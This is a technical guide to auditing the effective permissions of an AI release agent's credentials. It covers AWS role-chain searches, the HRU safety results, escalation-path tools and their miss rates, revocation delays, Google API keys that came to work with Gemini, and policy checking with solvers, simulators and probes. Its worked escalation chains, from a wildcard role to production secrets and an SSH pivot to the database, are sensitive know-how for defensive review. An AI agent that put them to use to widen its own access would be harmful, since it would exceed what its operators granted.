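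This procedure always ends if the reviewer works from a fixed snapshot, a record of all the principals, policies and stored secrets at one moment. Suppose the snapshot contains 200 credentials and the agent starts with 9. Each round either adds at least one of the other 191 or ends the search, so at most 191 rounds can add anything. AWS can issue any number of temporary credentials for the same role, but the reviewer counts them once. Policy changes can't make the search endless either, because the snapshot also contains a finite number of permissions. Two roles that can assume each other don't keep the search going, because returning to the first adds nothing.

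Hu and Khurshid use the same idea in a program for AWS. It finished within 40 seconds on their largest real configuration, which had 251 identities and 2,826 permissions.

Stopping the search after one round is quicker but can miss many permissions. Truffle Security's *TruffleHog Analyze* says its AWS analysis covers direct access and roles that a credential can assume in a single step. If one of those roles can assume another role, the reviewer has to continue the search.

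Each round should also retry links that failed earlier. An agent may find one principal that can edit a function and, two rounds later, another that can start it. With both, the agent can run its own code with the function's role. This works because editing and starting are separate requests. When the provider checks several permissions in a single request, the same principal must have all of them. For example, starting a virtual machine with an existing role requires permission to start the machine and permission to pass it that role. An agent that has each permission under a different principal can't combine them.

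### Ruling out false links

A permission to assume a role is often only half of what the agent needs, because the role's trust policy matters too. AWS's *AssumeRole* gives the rules. In the same account, either of two arrangements is enough:

- The role trusts the account as a whole, and the caller's own policy allows the caller to assume the role.
- The role's trust policy names the caller directly.

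If the role is in another account, the caller needs permission from both accounts. AWS explains that a policy on the caller that names the role isn't enough by itself. A reviewer who expands a wildcard in the caller's policy and counts every matching role as one the agent can assume will therefore overstate the agent's access.

The second arrangement can cause the opposite mistake, because an agent may be able to assume a role that its own policy doesn't mention. The reviewer therefore has to search the trust policies as well. This is fairly easy because AWS generally doesn't allow partial wildcards in the names of trusted principals, though a trust policy can still cover a whole account or everyone.

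Other links have their own requirements. Datadog Security Labs examines the permission to edit Lambda functions, which gains the holder nothing unless the account has a function with a role. The holder also needs a way for that function to be started, such as another permission or a schedule that somebody else set up.

A condition that the agent can't meet also rules out a link. If the reviewer can't tell whether a condition holds, it is safer to follow the link and mark everything beyond it as "unconfirmed", because dropping the link could hide a whole chain.

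### The release assistant's role chain

Suppose a developer has added a second statement to the assistant's AWS policy, to let it collect usage figures for the release notes:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
"Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/shop-*"
```

Three roles in the account match this pattern, and two of them trust the assistant:

| Role | Trusted principals | Can the assistant assume it? | What the role can do |
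|---|---|---|---|
| `shop-reports` | The whole account | Yes | Read usage figures |
| `shop-deploy` | The deployment system and the assistant | Yes | Read five secrets |
| `shop-admin` | One administrator | No | Manage the whole account |

The first round therefore adds two roles to the nine credentials. `shop-reports` leads nowhere else, but in the second round `shop-deploy` opens the five secrets:

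| Secret | What it lets the assistant do | Does it add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Production database password | Read, change or delete all customer and order data | Yes |
| Payment key | Refund any payment | Yes |
| Email key | Send email from the company's address | Yes |
| Test database password | The same as `TEST_DB_URL`, which the assistant already has | No |
| Monitoring key | Nothing, because somebody revoked it | No |

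The inventory now has 14 entries. If none of the three new credentials gives access to another, this part of the search ends with the third round. The reviewer still has to look for credentials on the six hosts that accept the SSH key, especially `prod-2`, where the assistant can read every file.

The production database accepts connections only from production hosts. The assistant's CI job doesn't run on one, but the SSH key lets the assistant run commands on `prod-1` and connect to the database from there. The assistant needs both the AWS role and the SSH key to access the database. A reviewer who looked only at AWS might miss this and conclude that the password was useless to the assistant.

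None of this appears in the workflow description. Deleting the new statement from the assistant's policy closes only the link to `shop-reports`. The assistant could still assume `shop-deploy`, because that role's trust policy names the assistant and both roles are in the same account. An administrator has to remove the assistant from that trust policy too. If the assistant has already read the database password, the company also needs to change it, because the old password would still work after the link is closed.

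### Why the general problem has no solution

The snapshot makes this search possible. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied the more general question of whether a right can ever spread to somebody who doesn't have it, given everything users might do in future.

Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell contains the subject's rights to that object, such as "read" or "own". The table changes through commands, which can first check whether certain rights are present and then add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another subject the right to read it.

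A command *leaks* a right if it puts the right into a table cell that didn't contain it. The starting table is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. A leak can be acceptable, since any useful system has to let people share things. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system in their model. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They represent each square of the tape as a subject and write commands that imitate the machine's steps. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The commands leak a particular right if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine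 will reach its final state, so none can decide safety for every system.

Harrison and colleagues note that this result doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system. They also show that the question is decidable if every command makes only one change, although they consider such systems too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, identify an error in the original analysis of how hard that restricted case is and give a corrected proof. The error doesn't affect the main result.

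If commands can't create anything, safety becomes decidable, but the calculation may still take far too long. This is partly because commands can delete rights as well as add them, so their order matters. The reviewer's procedure avoids this problem by assuming that the agent keeps everything it gains. As a result, the procedure may list two permissions that the agent could never have at the same time, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a search that finishes quickly.

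Assuming that rights never disappear wouldn't be enough without the fixed snapshot. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, safety is undecidable in general even in systems that never remove rights.

The snapshot leaves out principals that the agent could create and changes that other people make later. The reviewer can cover some of this by treating the power to create principals as a permission. If an agent can create users and write their policies, the reviewer can record that it can obtain any permission in the account, up to the organization's limits, without listing every user it might create. Changes by other people are harder to predict, so the reviewer has to take a new snapshot from time to time.

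Some models allow creation and are still easy to analyze. One is the take-grant model. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in 1976, and the time needed to decide safety in it grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*. The model represents subjects and objects as points in a graph and rights as arrows between them. A subject with the "take" right over another point can take any right that point has, and a subject with the "grant" right can give that point any right it has itself. Because the rules are simple, safety depends on whether certain kinds of path connect the points. Assuming a role is similar to taking, but cloud policies also have conditions and denials, which the basic take-grant model lacks.

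### Graph tools

Several programs carry out this kind of search for AWS, including NCC Group's well-known *Principal Mapper* (PMapper). It downloads the account's users, roles and policies and draws each user or role as a point in a graph. Unit 42, a security research group, explains that PMapper draws an arrow between two points if one user or role can authenticate as the other. PMapper uses its own simulation of AWS's rules to decide which requests would succeed. NCC Group's *Tool Release Principal Mapper v1.1.0 Update* says that it also takes the organization's SCPs into account when it draws the arrows.

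When a reviewer asks who can perform an operation, PMapper checks each principal's own permissions and those of every principal it can reach. NCC Group gives the example of a user who can't read a stored file but can start a virtual machine that can read it.

Newer tools cover more kinds of link. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) lists over 150 relationships across more than 20 types of AWS resource. This is the vendor's own count, and it doesn't measure how accurately the product detects those relationships.

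Three sets of tests have measured how many known escalation paths the tools miss. An escalation path is a link or chain of links that gives a principal more permissions than it started with.

- Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* tested four tools in 2021 on 31 paths that its author had set up deliberately.
- Hu and Khurshid used the same 31 paths, 500 synthetic configurations and 2 real ones from a cloud security startup. A language model wrote the synthetic configurations, and the researchers checked them by hand.
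- haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) set up 57 paths in a new account and ran five tools. The author wrote one of the tools, cloud-audit, and 25 of the paths came from its catalog, so the other 32 make a fairer comparison.

| Test | PMapper missed | Pacu missed | Cloudsplaining missed | Prowler missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop Fox, 31 paths | 29% | 32% | 39% | Not tested |
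| Hu and Khurshid, the same 31 | 29% | 32% | 39% | Not tested |
| Hu and Khurshid, 500 synthetic | 12% | 20% | 26% | Not tested |
| Hu and Khurshid, 2 real | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| haitmg.pl, 32 paths | 56% | Not tested | 38% | 3% |

Hu and Khurshid's program found every path in their tests. That is encouraging, but they designed both the program and the synthetic test, and two real configurations are too few to estimate a general error rate.

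The results for PMapper also conflict. It found 22 of Bishop Fox's 31 paths in 2021 but only 14 of 32 in haitmg.pl's test, which used a slightly larger version of the same set. Scoring may partly explain the difference. haitmg.pl matched names in the tools' output automatically and says that PMapper reports only paths to full administrator access. Hu and Khurshid claim that PMapper can't detect any links through new keys or changed code, but Bishop Fox's table shows it detecting some of both.

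None of these tests gives a reliable rate of false links. Hu and Khurshid assume that no tool reports any. But Bishop Fox found that all four tools it tested failed to evaluate conditions fully, and that Pacu and Cloudsplaining also ignored which resources a policy covered. Either failing can cause a tool to report links that don't exist.

Using several tools finds more paths than using one, but still misses some. In December 2025, Datadog Security Labs reported that 27 of the 65 paths in its public catalog, or 42%, were not detected by any open-source tool it had evaluated. The catalog didn't yet include links through readable credentials, such as the assistant's five secrets.

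A tool's overall score may also be a poor guide to whether it finds the kind of chain the reviewer is looking for. Prowler missed only one of haitmg.pl's 32 paths, but that path was a chain of three role assumptions, which PMapper found. PMapper missed a path in which a principal could read a stored secret. PMapper's last release was in January 2022, and it ran in haitmg.pl's test only with an outdated version of Python.

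A reviewer could ask PMapper who can read the production database secret, and the answer should include the release assistant, by way of `shop-deploy`. PMapper wouldn't show what the password in that secret gives access to, or that the assistant needs its SSH key to use the password, so the reviewer has to add those links by hand.

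## Old credentials and permissions that change after issue

The search for further credentials works from a snapshot, so its result describes what the release assistant could do on one day. Some of those credentials will still work years later, and by then they may allow something different. Four situations can mislead a reviewer:

- **A credential outlives its task.** The host `test-1` still accepts the assistant's SSH key, although an engineer was only trying it out there.
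- **A credential outlives its owner's job.** The lead engineer leaves the company, but the token they created keeps working.
- **Someone believes they have revoked a credential, but a system still accepts it.**
- **A credential's permissions grow while the secret stays the same.** This is the hardest to notice, because nothing changes on the machine where the agent runs.

### Credentials that nobody needs any more

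In *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, a Help Net Security interview, Itamar Apelblat says his company, Token Security, found that 65.4% of the "agentic chatbots" it studied had never been used but still had working credentials. He says business users often create these chatbots outside the normal access review process, and that 51% of the chatbots' external actions use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth.

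Token Security sells products for managing such credentials, so its figure is at best a rough sign of how common the problem is. A chatbot that nobody has used may also be new rather than abandoned. GitGuardian's larger count of secrets in MCP configuration files shows how many still worked, but not whether anybody needed them.

When someone leaves a company, what a credential they created can still access depends on whose account it belongs to. Suppose the lead engineer resigns and the company removes them from its GitHub organization. If all 40 repositories are private, the assistant's token loses access to the company's 3, including the one the assistant reads. But the token belongs to the engineer's personal GitHub account, which the company can't close, and the customers haven't removed that account's access to their repositories. The assistant can still read the customers' 37 repositories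 and write to 22 of them, though it doesn't need any of the 37.

Somebody will probably notice that the assistant has stopped working and give it a new token. The old token may remain in the tool-server configuration, the second place the reviewer found it. The lead engineer can revoke it, and anyone else with a copy can do so by reporting it through GitHub's interface for exposed tokens.

The engineer's departure doesn't affect the assistant's AWS role, which belongs to the company. It doesn't affect the SSH key either, so if the engineer kept a copy of the private key, they can still use it from any machine the hosts accept.

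### What revocation stops

Some systems check a credential on every request, while others check it only when a session begins. Revocation can therefore leave a lot running:

| Credential | Usual lifetime | What revocation stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Until someone deletes it, unless it has an expiry date | New requests with that key | Sessions and other keys the holder has already obtained with it |
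| OAuth refresh token | Often weeks or months | New access tokens | On some platforms, access tokens already issued |
| Signed access token | Usually minutes or hours | Nothing, if the service checks only the signature and expiry time | Requests until the token expires |
| AWS role session | 15 minutes to 12 hours | Depends on which policy the administrator changes | Possibly the whole session |
| SSH key | No limit, unless a host sets one | New logins on the hosts that remove it | Open connections, and logins on every other host |
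| Database password | Usually no limit | New connections | Open connections |

A few providers remove unused keys. For example, GitHub deletes a personal access token after a year without use. This helps with forgotten tokens, but the rule never deletes the token of an agent that runs every night, even if the agent needs little of the token's access.

A service that receives a signed token can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service may keep accepting the token after access has been revoked. Suppose an application on Microsoft's platform gets a one-hour access token at 10:00, and an administrator revokes its refresh token at 10:05. The application can't get another access token, but the existing one may work until 11:00. Microsoft can end access sooner after certain events, such as an administrator disabling the user's account, if both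 the application and the service support this.

AWS sessions are more complicated because AWS checks different policies at different times. It checks a role's trust policy only when someone assumes the role. If the assistant assumes `shop-deploy` at 11:30 for an hour, and an administrator removes the assistant from the trust policy at noon, the assistant can still read the role's five secrets until 12:30.

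However, AWS checks the role's permissions on every request. If the administrator instead removes the role's permission to read the secrets, this also affects sessions that are already open, usually within seconds. AWS also has a command for revoking active sessions, which adds a denial to the role for every session issued before that moment. Revoking sessions also interrupts the deployment system, which uses the same role and has to request new credentials. The administrator should change the trust policy before revoking sessions, because otherwise the assistant can start a new one.

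sshd checks an SSH key at login. Deleting the key from `authorized_keys` doesn't close a connection already open, and a client can start further commands over that connection without logging in again. The administrator therefore has to end open connections as well.

### Keys that work after deletion

Even when a system checks the key on every request, a deletion may take time to reach it. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured this delay for the security company Aikido. In each of 10 trials, he created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

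Deleted Google API keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google's deletion dialog reads, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute, and service-account keys after about five seconds.

The longest delay could exceed 23 minutes, since there were only 10 trials and Leon deliberately kept the number of requests low. It could also be shorter by now, because Google reopened his report on May 22, 2026 and gave it high priority, after first closing it without planning a fix.

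The delay makes it hard for a reviewer to confirm that a deleted key has stopped working. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, because some of Google's servers had registered the deletion and others had not. One refused request is therefore weak evidence that the key has stopped working. Leon recommends assuming that a deleted key works for 30 minutes and watching its traffic during that time.

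Even a much shorter delay can be dangerous if the key can create other credentials. Leon cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted AWS key worked for about four seconds, long enough to create a new one. After revoking such a key, the reviewer should check for credentials created shortly before or after the deletion.

People can also believe they have revoked a credential when they have only deleted a copy. Removing `GH_TOKEN` from the assistant's settings file doesn't revoke the token on GitHub. Replacing a key can also leave the old one working. An AWS user can have two active access keys at once, which allows programs to switch to a new key without interruption, but the old key works until someone deactivates it.

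### The Google Maps keys that opened Gemini

Google's standard API keys begin with `AIza` and identify the project that Google should bill. For years, Google told developers that these keys were not secrets. Its instructions for Maps had them paste a key into the code of a web page, where any visitor could read it. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how such a key could become a sensitive credential:

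1. A developer creates a key for Maps and puts it on a public website.
2. Later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, perhaps for an internal prototype.
3. The Maps key now works with Gemini too, and Google doesn't warn anyone.

An unrestricted Google API key worked with every API enabled in its project, and Google made new keys unrestricted by default. Once a project enabled the Gemini API, anyone who copied an unrestricted key from the project's website could read cached content and files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, and could run up charges. A reviewer who had listed the key's permissions before the Gemini API was enabled would have been right at the time.

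Leon and his colleagues at Truffle Security searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 keys that worked with Gemini. The keys' owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. Willison (2026) notes that the researchers tested the keys by requesting Gemini's list of models. The researchers therefore counted keys that Gemini accepted, and some of the projects may have had no private files to read.

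The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) also cites the security company Quokka, which found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. That figure is larger but less informative, because it counts keys whether or not they worked with Gemini.

Truffle Security reported the problem on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. The researchers then sent examples from Google's own websites. One key had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, on a page that didn't use AI. On December 2, Google reclassified the report as a bug, and in January it classified the problem as a form of privilege escalation.

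How much harm the problem caused is less clear. According to The Hacker News, a Reddit user claimed that a stolen key had led to charges of $82,314 in two days, compared with their usual $180 a month. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions other developers who reported bills of $10,000 and $1 million. These are the victims' own accounts, and they don't establish that any of the keys began as a Maps key, since a thief could run up the same bill with a key made for Gemini.

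### What Google has changed since March 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Gemini begins blocking unrestricted keys that have been dormant for a long time |
| May 28, 2026 | New keys from Google AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, become "auth keys" |
| June 19, 2026 | Gemini begins rejecting all unrestricted standard keys |
| September 2026 (planned) | Gemini rejects all standard keys |

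Truffle Security reports that Google also began requiring anyone who creates a key in its cloud console to choose at least one API for the key.

An auth key belongs to a service account, and Google processes requests made with the key under that account's identity. By default, the key works only with the Gemini API. Truffle Security says the new design fixes the core problem. This seems right for Gemini, since enabling the Gemini API no longer turns an unrestricted Maps key into a Gemini credential.

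Google may have carried out, postponed or dropped the September cutoff. It had removed the notice about the cutoff by September 26, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's documentation. A reviewer who finds a standard key explicitly restricted to Gemini should therefore assume that it still works until a test shows otherwise.

Google planned another check for apps that use Gemini through Firebase, its platform for app developers. From November 2, 2026, Firebase was due to reject requests from apps that couldn't prove they were genuine, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026). Developers could delay this until January 21, 2027.

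Google keys still need repeated review after these changes. The June change applies to Gemini, so an old unrestricted key may still gain access to another API if someone enables it in the key's project. An auth key's access can also change if an administrator gives its service account another role or removes the key's default restriction to Gemini.

### Other ways permissions grow

Let $P(t)$ be a credential's effective permissions at time $t$. Between an old review at $t_1$ and a new one at $t_2$, the credential has gained:

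$$\text{gained} = P(t_2) \setminus P(t_1)$$

The reviewer should compare the lists of permissions, not just the totals, because the permissions can change while the total stays the same. For example, the assistant could lose access to ten harmless files and gain access to ten payroll files.

Here are four ordinary events that would give the release assistant more access:

| Event | Credential affected | Before | After |
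|---|---|---|---|
| Someone creates a bucket called `shop-payroll` | AWS role with a wildcard | List, read, upload and delete in 4 buckets | The same in 5 buckets |
| A customer raises the lead engineer from Read to Write in one repository | Classic GitHub token | Write to 25 repositories | Write to 26 |
| The release engineer joins a group that can edit 200 files they couldn't open before | Drive grant | Edit 3,500 files | Edit 3,700 |
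| A new server starts using the test machines' shared home directories | SSH key | Log in to 6 hosts | Log in to 7 |

The people who make these changes may never have heard of the release assistant. The customer, for instance, only wants to let the lead engineer fix a bug.

Narrow limits prevent much of this growth. With the single-bucket AWS policy and the fine-grained GitHub token, the assistant would gain no access from the new bucket or the engineer's new role.

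Permissions can also grow when somebody removes a denial. If an administrator lifts the organization's ban on deleting buckets so that another team can clean up old ones, the assistant can delete buckets too. A reviewer who had recorded why the assistant couldn't delete buckets would know to check it again.

Vendors can also expand a credential's access by adding operations to a scope, role or API. In May 2026, Google added managed agents to the Gemini API. These agents can run code, manage files and browse the web in a Google-hosted sandbox. In September, it added an endpoint for creating custom voices. An existing key restricted to the Gemini API, but not to particular methods within it, probably gained at least some of these functions. An agent holding a key created for summarising text might now be able to start another agent and charge it to the key's owner.

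### When to list the permissions again

The reviewer doesn't need to repeat the whole search after every change. Most events affect only some of the credentials:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Someone enables an API in a cloud project | Every API key belonging to the project |
| Someone creates a bucket, repository, project or host | Wildcards, inherited roles and lists of accepted SSH keys that might cover it |
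| A credential's owner is promoted, changes teams or leaves | Their tokens, OAuth grants and copies of shared keys |
| An administrator changes a group, role, policy or denial | Every principal the change affects, and the links between them |
| A vendor changes what a scope or role includes | Every credential that uses it |
| The agent gets a new tool, connector or machine | The inventory of credentials |
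| The agent's task changes or ends | Whether each credential still has a purpose |
| Someone revokes or replaces a credential | The old credential, its open sessions and any credentials it created |

Cloud audit logs can produce alerts for many of these events, but not for a promotion at a customer's company. So the reviewer should also repeat the full search regularly, and more often for agents that can reach production systems.

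During each review, "last used" dates can help find old credentials. If nobody has used a key for three years, the assistant's weekly release probably doesn't depend on it, and the reviewer should ask the key's owner why it still exists. The date doesn't prove that the key is unneeded, though, because the job that uses it might run only once a year or during an outage.

Usage records can also be incomplete. Google notes that requests made with auth keys don't appear in a service account's usage metrics, so an account can look idle even if an agent uses it every day with one of these keys.

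A recent last-used date can be misleading too. If several programs share a key, the date may not show which of them used it. The latest use may be the reviewer's own "who am I" request, so the reviewer should write down the existing date before sending one.

If the owner isn't sure whether anything needs a credential, disabling it before deleting it is safer. On AWS, an administrator can deactivate an access key and turn it back on if a program fails. The key should stay off long enough to cover the least frequent job that might use it, which for an annual report means a year. Google lets administrators restore a deleted API key, so the reviewer should keep the key in the inventory until it can no longer be restored, and note who can restore it.

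## Testing the list of permissions

The reviewer has worked out most of the release assistant's permissions by reading scopes, policies and vendors' tables. The resulting list is a prediction of what the system will allow. It may include permissions the assistant doesn't have (false positives) and may leave out permissions it does have (misses). Misses are usually worse, because nobody will restrict a permission they don't know about.

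Four kinds of evidence can test the list:

| Evidence | What the reviewer needs | What it can prove | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Permission to read every policy that applies | What the rules allow, including permissions nobody has used | Leaves out policies the reviewer can't see |
| Provider's simulator | Permission to run it and read the policies | How the rules treat a particular request, without sending it | Ignores some kinds of policy and relies on conditions the reviewer types in |
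| Probe | The credential and the owners' authorization | That the system allowed or refused this request at this moment | The answer can be ambiguous, and the request can change something |
| Logs of past use | Access to the audit logs | That the agent has used a permission | Leaves out every permission the agent hasn't used |

### Comparing policies with a solver

Nobody can check a policy by trying every possible request, because a single wildcard can match an endless number of names. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool AWS built to solve this problem. Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. To compare two policies, it then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

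In the paper's example, a university keeps an exam and its answers in a folder called `cs240`. Under policy $X$, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants (TAs) may read both files. Policy $Y$ has two rules:

1. Allow everyone to read every file in `cs240`.
2. Deny students the answers.

Let $p$ be the principal and $r$ the file. Every request here is a request to read, so the formulas can leave out the operation:

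$$X = (p = \text{student} \land r = \text{exam}) \lor \big(p = \text{TA} \land (r = \text{exam} \lor r = \text{answers})\big)$$

$$Y = (r \text{ is in cs240}) \land \lnot(p = \text{student} \land r = \text{answers})$$

The solver checks whether $Y$ allows anything that $X$ doesn't by looking for values that make $Y \land \lnot X$ true. One solution is a stranger asking for the answers, because the first rule of $Y$ lets everyone in, the second keeps out only students, and $X$ gives strangers no access. The solver then checks the reverse, $X \land \lnot Y$, and finds no solution, so $Y$ allows everything that $X$ does. $Y$ is therefore strictly more permissive than $X$, and it makes the whole folder public.

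When the solver finds no solution, the result covers every possible request, even for files that don't exist yet, which no number of individual tests could do.

The method also finds mistakes that are hard to see by reading a policy. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue policy that seems to allow messages from only one source. Its condition uses the operator `ForAllValues`, which is satisfied if a request doesn't specify a source, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

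Zelkova answered 99% of a million sampled questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it can't handle or the solvers run out of time. The 2018 version reported which policy was more permissive but didn't give an example request to prove it.

AWS customers can now run similar comparisons themselves. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes checks for whether an edited policy grants new access, whether a policy grants a particular permission, and whether a resource policy can allow public access. In one example, the first check fails because the new policy allows the same actions as the old one but omits a condition.

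Checking policies one at a time can still give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in account 111 that tries to read a file in account 222's bucket. The bucket's policy allows account 111, and Ace's own policy allows Ace to read the bucket. AWS allows the request because the bucket's owner has let account 111 decide who gets access. But a tool that looks only for Ace in the bucket policy finds no match and reports a denial.

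Barnett and colleagues, who work at AWS, built a model that checks the bucket policy for both the role and its account. Its results matched those of AWS's real authorization engine in all of the tests, which numbered about 1,500. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, and the tests revealed two unusual cases that it didn't capture. AWS has since changed the documentation, but a reviewer who carefully follows the published rules may still get a rare combination of policies wrong.

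### What simulators leave out

AWS's policy simulator takes a principal, an operation and a resource, and returns "allowed" or "denied" without sending a real request. This makes it useful for operations that nobody wants to try, such as deleting a bucket. However, AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* lists several gaps:

- It doesn't support resource control policies.
- It doesn't use real values for conditions such as the time or network address, so the reviewer has to supply them.
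- Outside the console, it doesn't retrieve a resource's policy, so the reviewer has to supply that too.
- Its results can be wrong for role chaining (using one role to assume another), for VPC endpoint policies (rules on a private network connection to AWS), and for resources with several policies.

These gaps can cause both kinds of error. A resource control policy can only remove permissions, so ignoring one can produce a false positive. A bucket policy can add permissions, so leaving one out can produce a miss.

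AWS updated the simulator on July 30, 2026. *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features* (Akaike, 2026) reports that the simulator can now evaluate service control policies with conditions, which it previously got wrong. Older guides may still list this as a limitation. The console has no field for the account that owns a resource, so the simulator treats another company's bucket as if it were in the same account (Akaike, 2026).

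This matters for the release assistant, whose policy covers every bucket with a name starting with `shop-`. If an outsider owned `shop-exports-archive`, the console would show that the assistant could upload files there, even if the outsider had never allowed it. The command-line version can simulate the request correctly, but only if the reviewer has the other account's bucket policy. AWS recommends checking the simulator's results against the live environment.

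Google's simulator instead tests whether a proposed policy change would have affected recent activity. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, it retrieves the access attempts from the last 90 days, replays them under the current and proposed policies, and reports any differences. If an agent has permission to delete a database but hasn't used that permission in those 90 days, the simulator won't report any difference from removing it.

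The simulator also can't evaluate conditions, supports resources from only six services, and fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries to replay. According to Google Cloud, a separate version for deny policies ignores the logs of federated workload identities. A CI job that exchanges an identity token for cloud access may use such an identity, so the simulation could miss how a new denial would affect an agent in that job.

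To check a single permission, the reviewer can instead use Google's Policy Troubleshooter. According to Google Cloud, the tool takes a principal, a permission and a resource, and examines allow policies, deny policies and access boundaries together.

### Sending probes

A probe tests the real system, including any rules the reviewer didn't know about. The safest probes use a dry run, in which the server checks the caller's permission but doesn't carry out the request. On EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, a dry run always returns an error. AWS's *dryRun* explains that `DryRunOperation` means the caller has permission, while `UnauthorizedOperation` means it doesn't.

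AWS adds the DryRun option one service at a time. Its Key Management Service has it, and Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) reports that Kinesis Data Streams, a service for moving data between programs, got it on September 1, 2026. The reviewer has to check whether each operation supports it.

TruffleHog Analyze, Truffle Security's tool for examining keys, works with services that may have no dry run. Truffle Security's *Self-discovery analyzers* describes three techniques:

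1. It reads the key's scope from response headers and API endpoints, as the reviewer did with the assistant's GitHub token.
2. It sends requests that don't change anything and uses the answers to test permissions.
3. It sends malformed requests to endpoints that would normally change something, and looks for permission errors.

The third technique works if the server checks permissions before it checks the content of the request. A caller without permission then gets a permission error, while a caller with permission gets an error about the content. This is also the riskiest technique, because the server may carry out the operation if it accepts a request that the tester thought was invalid.

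At launch, according to Ayrey, the tool could analyze about 30 of the more than 800 types of key that TruffleHog could detect. It can also save a list of every API call it makes, which a reviewer can use to show the system's owner exactly what happened during a test.

Even a probe that looks harmless can have side effects. If the reviewer uses the assistant's SSH key to run `id` on `staging-1` to see which account it opens, the host will ignore `id` and restart the service, because that is the key's forced command. Creating a test branch on GitHub can start a CI job. The simulator is a better way to test bucket deletion than trying it on an empty bucket. The organization denies deletion, so a real attempt would probably leave the account with a bucket that its own administrators can't delete.

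Sending too many probes can cause problems too. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* warns that it may ban an integration that keeps sending requests after reaching a rate limit. EC2's rate limits apply to a whole account in each region, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors*, so a large batch of probes could slow down the company's production software. As with the SSH queries, the reviewer should warn the security team before the test.

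The reviewer needs authorization from the owner of the credential and the owner of the system, who may be different people. The lead engineer can approve the use of their GitHub token, but 37 of the 40 repositories it can access belong to customers and partners. The reviewer shouldn't create a branch in a customer's repository to see whether the token allows it. For those 37 repositories, the lead engineer's recorded role and the token's scopes are enough evidence.

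### Interpreting the answers

A successful probe shows that the system allowed one operation on one resource at one time. Failures are harder to interpret:

| Answer | What it may mean | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub returns "404 Not Found" | The repository doesn't exist, the token can't access it, or the request has the wrong address or method | Send the same request with a credential that has access |
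| GitHub returns "403 Forbidden" | The token lacks permission, or the reviewer has reached a rate limit | Read the error message and rate-limit headers |
| S3 returns "403 Access Denied" for a file | The caller can't read the file, or the file is missing and the caller can't list the bucket | Try a file that definitely exists |
| A list comes back empty | There is no data, or the credential can't see it | Compare it with an administrator's list |
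| The server returns a validation error | The caller has permission but the request is faulty, or the server hasn't checked permission yet | Send the same request with a credential that lacks permission |

GitHub returns "not found" when outsiders request a private repository, so that they can't learn it exists. S3, by contrast, can return "access denied" for a file that doesn't exist, as AWS's *How can I troubleshoot the 404 "NoSuchKey" error from Amazon S3?* explains. If the reviewer misspells a file's name while testing a role that can read files but not list them, they may wrongly conclude that the role can't read anything.

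A second credential can serve as a control for validation errors, like the control key in the study of SSH servers. If a credential that definitely lacks the permission gets the same error, the server must be checking the request's content before the permission, so the error can't be used to tell whether the first credential has the permission.

Error messages can help, but they may be incomplete. For fine-grained tokens, GitHub's `X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions` header lists the permissions an endpoint requires. In January, AWS (2026) began naming the policy that caused a denial, if the caller and the policy belong to the same account or organization. But AWS says that an S3 error gives only one reason when several apply, so the request may still fail after an administrator removes the policy named in the error.

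Sometimes the probe tests the wrong credential. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a post on Railway's support forum, brezzy1337 reported that a personal API token could create services but not delete them. The developer had tested creation with throwaway services and had generated a new token, but every deletion returned "Not Authorized". They suspected that Railway had blocked deletion through the API.

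A Railway employee replied that the error came from a check that applies only to OAuth tokens, so the developer's program must have been sending one. A personal token would have let the program delete the service, because the developer was an administrator. brezzy1337 agreed that the code was probably using the wrong token. Nobody in the thread reported repeating the test, so the explanation is unconfirmed, but it fits Railway's documentation on the two types of token.

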